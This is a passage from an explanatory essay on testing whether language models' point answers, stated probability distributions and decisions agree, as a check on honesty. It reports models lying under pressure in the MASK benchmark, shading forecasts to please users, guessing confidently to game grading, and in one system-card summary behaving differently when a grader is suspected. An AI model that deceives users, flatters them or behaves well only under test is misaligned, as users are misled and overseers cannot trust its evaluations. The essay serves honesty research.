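where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The slope b must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z is −a/b. If that point is at 20% and b is 4, the model says "yes" 90% of the time when its latent belief is 30% and only 4% of the time when it is 10%. If b is 1, the figures are 63% and 31%, so the belief is a much weaker guide. The decisions of the stronger models came closer to a sharp threshold.

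Smolin and Wilder fitted these curves to most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. The score was how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

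The approach also worked on kinds of decisions and subjects left out of the fitting. Curves fitted to two of the areas predicted decisions in the third with high accuracy for the most capable models, but much less accurately for weaker ones.

The most useful result for a coherence check is that, in the best models, one plain question captures most of the latent belief. The stated probability alone predicted well enough to give over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together. For example, if chance was 0.50 and the other answers together scored 0.90, the stated probability would score over 0.86. In weak models, the latent belief predicted less, and the stated probability was a much poorer summary of it.

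### Matched thresholds, bets and error costs

Good rankings don't guarantee that the numbers themselves are right. If a model halved every probability before stating it, the order of the cases would stay the same and the rankings would be just as good. Smolin and Wilder have a way to detect this, because 12 of their decision prompts form matched sets that should produce the same decision:

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: gain if the event is true, with a loss of 1 point if not | Cost of missing a true case, relative to a false alarm |
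|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 points | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 points | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 points | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 points | 19 times |

A bet that gains r points with probability p and otherwise loses 1 is worth taking when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Penalties for errors give the same threshold, as in the earlier mushroom example. A model that halved its stated probabilities but acted on the full ones would start to screen at a stated 10% when the instructions set a threshold of 20%.

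The paper plots thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed thresholds in all three versions, so its stated probabilities were roughly on the scale it acted on. The weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and showed framing effects, meaning that their decisions on the same choice changed with the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action described another way. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be ordinary caution about gambling rather than irrationality.

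The weaker models' decisions still varied with a common latent belief. These models may have something like a degree of belief without being able to convert it reliably into a number or a threshold. A mismatch between two of their reports could then be an error in that conversion.

### Variation between reasoning runs

A sceptic could object that the 16 answers agree only because they all depend on the same evidence. For an elderly patient with diabetes, the model should both state a high probability and recommend screening, even if it produces the two answers in unrelated ways.

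A further experiment by Smolin and Wilder partly answers this objection. For 30 cases in each area, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without settling on a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, getting a probability each time. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model followed.

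They also found that answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Because the facts of the case were identical, the extra agreement must come from something particular to the run. Answers from different runs still predicted each other fairly well, which suggests that the belief comes partly from the model and partly from the individual run.

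This complicates the advice to ask for the point answer and the distribution in separate conversations. The model may reason to slightly different conclusions in each, so the two reports may differ even if both are honest.

An examiner could remove this noise from the experiment by having the model reason about next year's inflation once, without giving any figures, and then requesting each report in a separate continuation of that text. The model couldn't copy one report into another, but all of them would start from the same reasoning.

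### Confidence and the decision to answer

The studies so far show that stated probabilities and decisions are correlated, but not that confidence *causes* decisions. Evidence for a causal link comes mostly from experiments in which models can decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered factual multiple-choice questions and were then given the same questions with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, mostly on questions where the token probability of its original answer had been low.

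The researchers then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering, by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguished its confident answers from its doubtful ones. The model declined to answer 28.2% of the questions when they left it alone, 66.5% when they pushed its confidence down as far as they could, and 7.0% when they pushed it up.

This is strong evidence that something like confidence drives the decision, but the researchers derived the pattern from token probabilities, not from what the model stated. The study's evidence for verbalized confidence is only correlational. In all four models, verbalized confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities, but it was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers.

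*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) follows up this last result. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Across 46 combinations of model, test and wording, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average gap was 0.16 on the same scale, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities did not show this gap. The pattern was just as strong in models that reason before answering.

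Some difference of this kind would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because when a model withholds its least confident answers, its confidence perfectly predicts its decisions. For the four models that don't reason first, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but had almost no relation to correctness, at 0.49. In Gemma 4 31B, altering internal activity along a pattern linked specifically to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers. The earlier study lacked this causal evidence.

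Stated confidence may partly measure how ready the model is to stand by its answer. This could explain some of the mismatch with stated distributions, since a model can divide probability among all the possible outcomes without standing by any of them. It would also fit the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. If so, stated confidence can guide a model's actions and still be less accurate than the stated distribution.

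### Why the studies disagree

Differences in model capability explain part of the conflict. The betting and search experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder got their best results with much more capable models and found that coherence generally rose with capability. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

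The studies also measure different things. Gemini 3 Flash hardly reacted to penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, yet Kumaran found that, in at least three of four tests, its stated confidence was a better predictor of which answers it would withhold than of which were right. These results are compatible because confidence can determine which answers a model withholds even if the cut-off for withholding stays the same however large the penalty for a mistake.

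Results also depend on the prompt's wording and on which models are included. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models an explicit confidence threshold instead of a penalty. The threshold had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B with the original prompt, but with most of 20 rewordings the model declined over 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The study also excluded a Llama model because it declined only 4% of the time when free to do so. That model resembles those that did not respond to penalties, so the results from the remaining four may make the link between confidence and action look more general than it is.

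Smolin and Wilder also tested a different range of probabilities, with thresholds from 5% to 33.3%, whereas the large penalties required confidence of 91% or more. Smolin and Wilder's results show that a strong model can act sensibly when a small chance is worth taking seriously, but not that it would hold back when it is 80% sure and needs to be 99% sure.

The main limitation for the three-way check is that the best evidence concerns single events that are either true or false. A distribution over inflation rates contains many probabilities, and a model could act on its central estimate while ignoring the tails. None of these studies tests whether a stated histogram predicts decisions that depend on a quantity.

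Bets could extend the method to quantities such as inflation. In the worked example from the section on running the check, the model was 80% confident that inflation would be between 1.9% and 2.9%, which leaves at most a 20% chance that it will be above 3%. Its histogram put that chance at 55%. An examiner could offer a bet that gains 2 points if inflation is above 3% and loses 1 point otherwise, which is worth taking if the chance is more than a third. The model should accept if it acts on its histogram and decline if it acts on its stated confidence. The examiner could offer similar bets at other inflation rates to see which report better predicts what the model does, and repeat them as threshold and cost questions to rule out a general dislike of gambling.

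## What an inconsistency shows about honesty

Suppose that bets show a model acting on its histogram, yet its point answer is well below the histogram's median. It is tempting to conclude that the model is telling the user something it doesn't believe. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The stated distribution reports what the model believes.
2. The point answer does not fit that distribution.
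3. Neither chance nor a sensible choice of which number to report explains the misfit.
4. A model is dishonest if it gives an answer that departs from its belief for no such reason.

The check itself tests only the second premise.

### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is the most doubtful. Professional forecasters' histograms were often less accurate than their point predictions. For models, the best evidence that stated probabilities guide decisions is about single yes-or-no events, not histograms. An examiner therefore has to support this premise separately for each model and type of question.

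Premise 2 is a matter of measurement. It is clear-cut if the examiner asked for the median, but much less clear if they asked only for a forecast.

For premise 3, repeating the requests addresses chance as an explanation for the inconsistency. An unstated loss function is harder to rule out, because almost any answer is optimal under some loss function.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that someone else will believe it. Training could give a model a habit of quoting low inflation figures without giving it anything like that intention. The habit would still mislead users, but it probably wouldn't count as lying.

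A model can have a good reason for its answer and still not be candid. Suppose it reports the 75th percentile of its distribution for a flood's height, because underestimating floods is dangerous. An engineer who takes this for a central estimate will add her own safety margin and build the wall higher than she wanted. The loss function was reasonable, but the model should have said that its figure was cautious.

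Even if shading occurs, a single failed check is weak evidence of it. Suppose a model shades one answer in ten, and 60% of the shaded answers fail the check, while 15% of the unshaded answers fail because of noise or poor histograms. Out of 1,000 answers, 60 shaded and 135 unshaded answers would fail, so only 31% of the failures would involve shading. Cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 3% would raise that share to 69%.

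### Four explanations for the same gap

In the worked example from the section on running the check, the point answer is 2.4% and the histogram's median is about 3.1%. At least four things could produce this gap:

- The model shades its answer. Its decisions treat 3.1% as the central figure, but it gives 2.4% to a user who hopes for low inflation.
- The distribution is badly formed. The model's decisions fit 2.4%, but it puts too much probability on the high ranges when it fills in the table.
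- The reports vary at random. The model reasoned its way to a lower figure in one conversation than in the other.
- The answer follows an unstated loss function. The model treats over-prediction as about three times as bad as under-prediction.

Only the shaded answer is clearly dishonest. If the histogram is badly formed, the point answer is the better guide to what the model expects. If the model follows an unstated loss function, its honesty depends on whether the user knows what kind of number it is giving. If the prompt asked for the median, such a model also has not followed the instruction.

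The explanations can be true together, and the size of the gap doesn't help to tell them apart.

### Agreement that hides a problem

The check can't detect a model that distorts every report in the same way, such as by shifting both its point answer and its whole histogram down by 0.7 points.

Sincere mistakes can be just as consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so any method that looks for disagreement would miss the error. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured consistent errors in models that carry out multi-step tasks. It found that 61% of a Claude model's errors came from tasks on which it behaved consistently from run to run, often because an early wrong action committed it to the wrong path.

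Agreement between runs was still a reason to trust an answer in that study. For three of the four models, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points when the researchers counted only the tasks where all three runs agreed, which were 54% to 62% of the total. But a model that passes a consistency test may be honest and right, honest and wrong, or consistently misleading. Outcomes eventually show whether it was right. An examiner needs evidence from the model's decisions to tell an honest error from a consistent distortion, and a careful deceiver could distort its decisions too.

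### How grading rewards a confident guess

Training rewards a model for some answers more than others, although the model has no salary or reputation to protect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models confidently state falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

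Suppose a model assigns its best answer a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. Guessing is still better than declining at 1%, so always guessing gives the highest expected score.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for the 30% guess is then

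0.3 − 0.7 × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if t is below 30%:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.30 |
| 25% | 0.33 | +0.07 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

A guess at 30% fits the model's stated distribution if no other option has a higher probability. But if the model also says that it is 90% confident in the guess, it contradicts that distribution. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't discourage this because it ignores the stated confidence.

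Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect of such training on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. They rewarded it only for correct answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time, but it nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. On six other question sets, its accuracy was about the same as before training, but its calibration error rose from 40 to 46 points.

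Grading can also make an honest model look optimistic. If a test marks an estimate correct only when it is close to the true value, the best answer is near the peak of the distribution, which can be far below the mean for a repair bill. A model trained on such tests might give low estimates because low bills are the most common, and an examiner who compared those estimates with the mean might think the model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

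### Approval-seeking

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model would guess, but not why it would prefer good news. Human approval is a more natural explanation for that preference. Many developers train models on human ratings, usually by building a *reward model* that predicts which replies people will like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this process rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. *The MASK Benchmark* cites 2022 work by Perez and colleagues that found language models change their answers to appeal to different audiences.

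A simple calculation shows how approval could shift a forecast. Suppose the reward falls with the square of the error, and also falls by k for every percentage point of inflation in the forecast, because raters like good news. The average reward for an answer x is

−variance − (x − mean)² − kx,

which is highest when x = mean − k/2. If k is 1.4, the best answer is 0.7 points below the mean, however uncertain the forecast is. Under the asymmetric losses discussed earlier, the gap grows with the spread. A gap that stays the same size would therefore fit approval-seeking better, though real raters won't follow such a neat formula. They usually can't know next year's inflation either, so only a sense of what is plausible limits how far a pleasant answer can drift.

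There seems to be no direct evidence that raters prefer more optimistic numerical forecasts, so this explanation for a good-news bias is still a conjecture. Models' extra confidence in their own answers, described earlier, is even some evidence against flattery.

A model might also copy a bias from its training text without any reward for doing so. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text among the causes of false statements. Economists publish many point forecasts but few histograms, so if the point forecasts are biased towards good news, a model that learned from them could repeat that bias in its single answers but not in its distributions.

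### The comparison with a forecaster's career

The strategic explanation for forecasters' gaps was that they shade the numbers clients and journalists see. Training puts similar pressure on models. Graders and raters mostly see a single answer rather than a histogram, so any distortion should appear mainly in the point answer. The distortion could also persist when nobody is grading the answer, just as forecasters may give an anonymous survey the same figures they publish elsewhere.

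A model that flatters a user differs in motive from a forecaster who shades a prediction. The forecaster expects something in return, such as a client's goodwill next year. The model usually gets nothing from a particular user, and may flatter them because similar answers were rewarded during training. It can also do this without holding a different private view, because training may have shifted the distribution along with the answer.

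The contest among forecasters isn't a good analogy for language models either. A newspaper prize for the closest prediction encourages forecasters to differ from one another, but a benchmark that scores each answer separately gives a model no reason to differ from other models.

An examiner can easily have the same model report to a bank and then to a trade union with no memory of the first meeting, which an economist cannot do with a human forecaster.

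### The MASK benchmark

The MASK benchmark uses this advantage to test honesty directly. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wrote 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to say something false, and kept 500 private. Some ask the model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. Others give the model a fact in its private instructions and then encourage it to tell the user something different.

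Each scenario has a *pressure prompt* and concerns a single proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For most scenarios, the researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three separate times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the neutral one. The researchers count a mismatch as a lie, regardless of which claim is true.

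The original study tested 30 models, most of them now old. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When the researchers ran each scenario ten times and counted it as a lie if the model lied on any run, GPT-4o's rate rose to 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more often, partly because small models often had no consistent belief to contradict.

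Two further results suggest that these mismatches are more than noise. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using prompts designed to remove the pressure, its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had been either clearly honest or clearly dishonest. Adding a request to be honest also raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points.

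More recent scores are much higher. In an October 2026 version of the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, scores range from about 42% to 96% of scenarios without a lie. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's score can be higher than the rate at which it told the truth, because evasive replies and cases with no clear belief also count as "no lie". In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest in 47.6% of the scenarios, but its score on this measure would be 73.4%. Scale Labs reports that evasion or lack of belief accounts for roughly 25% to 35% of replies. *The MASK Benchmark* also counts lies of omission as evasion, although leaving out the truth can mislead people too.

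Asking for probabilities over all outcomes would extend the method to questions where the model is unsure. Suppose a model gives a product a 55% chance of shipping on time, but under pressure tells investors that it will ship on time. If the model also answered "yes" without pressure, comparing the two answers would find no lie. The probabilities would show that the model had left out a 45% chance of delay.

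Stated distributions would also reveal smaller distortions of numerical answers. If a model's neutral distribution for the poverty rate has a median of 11.4%, and it quotes 10.9% in a press release, the examiner can see whether 10.9% is near the middle of the distribution or far out in the tail. In some of the cases that MASK records as "no belief", the model might have a wide distribution and draw a different answer from it each time.

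On its own, the three-way check can find a gap, but the examiner has to guess at the motive. The check could borrow MASK's method, which gives the model a motive to lie and compares the result with a neutral condition.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens to the average gap when the examiner changes the question:

| Change | Shaded to please | Badly formed distribution | Random variation | Unstated loss function |
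|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user hopes for the opposite outcome | Gap reverses | No change | No average gap | No change |
| The prompt says both errors are equally costly | Gap may remain | No change | No average gap | Gap closes |
| The prompt reverses the costs | No reversal | No change | No average gap | Gap reverses |
| The examiner changes the histogram's format | No change | Gap often changes | No average gap | No change |

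These predictions assume that the model understands the changes and that the histogram itself stays put when the user's hopes or costs change.

The direction of an inconsistency is weak evidence of flattery on its own. A model might lean towards low inflation because its users like low inflation, because it copies economists who lean that way, or because it tends to give small numbers. The evidence is much stronger if the direction changes to suit the user. For example, an examiner could ask about the price of a house, once for a seller and once for a buyer, with the same evidence in both prompts. The honest median is then the same for both, so a model that quotes a high price to the seller and a low one to the buyer is probably responding to what they hope to hear.

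A prompt that changes the audience must not also add new information. *The MASK Benchmark* avoids phrases like "new evidence suggests" in its prompts because they could change what the model believes. The house prompts have the same problem if the seller mentions a new kitchen and the buyer doesn't.

The two users may also lose different amounts from an error, which could justify different answers. To separate the effect of a user's hopes from the effect of her costs, the examiner can choose a case where they would move the answer in opposite directions. Suppose a shop owner hopes for high sales, but each unsold unit would cost her three times as much as each missed sale. The model's distribution for sales is normal, with a median of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200. If the model chooses the best answer for her costs, it will give the 25th percentile, about 865 units. If it is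 trying to please her, it will give more than 1,000.

If the gap between a model's answer and the median of its stated distribution closes when the prompt says that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, that is evidence, but not proof, that the model was using an unstated loss function. A model that had been flattering the user might also change its answer if it treated the statement as a request to be serious. Reversing which error is worse is a stronger test, because a loss function should move the answer to the other side of the median, and flattery gives no reason to expect that shift.

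A gap that remains is also ambiguous if the model ignores penalties in general, as several models did in the experiments on penalties for wrong answers. The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study responded much more coherently to stated penalties, so a remaining gap in one of those models would be better evidence of shading.

The full pattern would show that the model's answers depend on what users want to hear, which is a good reason to distrust them whether or not the model intends to deceive. It would not prove such an intention.

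### Training a model to be coherent

A developer who finds such gaps might try to remove them through training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state the confidence that its repeated answers implied. He collected ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target for each question based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The targets therefore depended on an answer key as well as on how much the answers agreed.

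Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. Before training, the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. After training, the score fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Following the plan, Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt.

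In an unplanned run, Cacioli then trained it on all 2,000 questions, and the score rose to 0.774. When the targets were shuffled among the questions as a control, the score was 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. But the model had learned to say only 5% or 95%. Its "95%" answers were right 77% of the time and its "5%" answers 22% of the time, and accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. This result is exploratory and comes from a single small model.

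Damani and colleagues had more success by scoring the model's confidence against the truth. Their reward is

1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, minus (confidence − that result)².

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an average reward of −0.27, while stating 30% gives +0.09. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the average reward is p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the correct confidence.

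On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 3 points with this reward, compared with 37 points after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On the six other sets of questions, the error with this reward was still 21 points, compared with 46 points for the other model.

The training also improved coherence, although coherence wasn't part of the reward. When the model gave different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its average confidences in those answers added up to about 100%, as they should. On other sets of questions, the totals were often above 100%, but closer to it than after ordinary training.

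Rewarding calibration can make a model less accurate, depending on how the reward is applied. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration without correctness, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the reply that assessed confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 8 points.

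The logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, can cause a similar collapse even when correct answers also earn a point. An answer with an honest confidence of 30% scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained this way nearly always gave an invalid answer. The collapse didn't occur on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

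### Why rewarding agreement alone is risky

Rewarding agreement between the reports, with no reference to the truth, would be riskier still. In the inflation example, the model can close the gap by raising its answer from 2.4% to 3.1% or by lowering its histogram to match 2.4%, and both changes get the same reward. If raters also like the low figure, training would favour lowering the histogram, because raising the answer would lose their approval. Before the training, a cautious user could have discovered the higher figure by asking for the distribution. Afterwards, the model would pass the check and the user would have no warning.

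Nobody seems to have tested this with point answers and distributions, but researchers have tried rewarding agreement among repeated answers. The model answers a problem many times and earns a reward each time it gives its most common answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5 7B on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster than it did in training with the correct answers, without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

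Agreement rewards sometimes work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models with strong earlier training in a subject could improve when the reward came from their own outputs. If most of a model's common answers are already right, agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that performance can improve at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit the vote among its own answers. Safeguards can reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on those answers.

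The safest course is to score the answers and distributions against real outcomes, as Damani and colleagues did with confidence estimates, and to keep the coherence check out of training. If a developer trains a model to pass the check, passing is no longer much evidence that the model is honest.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might also pass because it recognizes the test. Three requests about the same quantity, one of them for a histogram with fixed ranges, don't look like an ordinary conversation. A model that notices this could answer carefully and consistently during the test and go back to flattering users afterwards.

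The 2026 evidence for such behaviour is suggestive but indirect. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to a reader's online summary of Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for the two, tests with access to the model's internals found that it sometimes changed its behaviour to satisfy a grader it suspected was there. This shows that suspicion of a test can affect a model's behaviour, but not that it makes a model's point answers and distributions more consistent.

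Using separate conversations makes it harder for a model to match its reports deliberately, because it can't see its other replies. But its reports can still match without any coordination if it answers candidly whenever it suspects a test, or if it always lowers its inflation forecasts by the same amount.

More natural prompts would help. The MASK scenarios avoid names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which make a prompt look artificial. An examiner could take point answers from real conversations, with the users' permission, and request the distributions later. The model would then have no reason to suspect a test when it gave the point answers, which matter most. If the gap between point answers and distributions is larger in these conversations than for the same questions in an obvious test, the model's good behaviour in the test is a poor guide to what it tells users.
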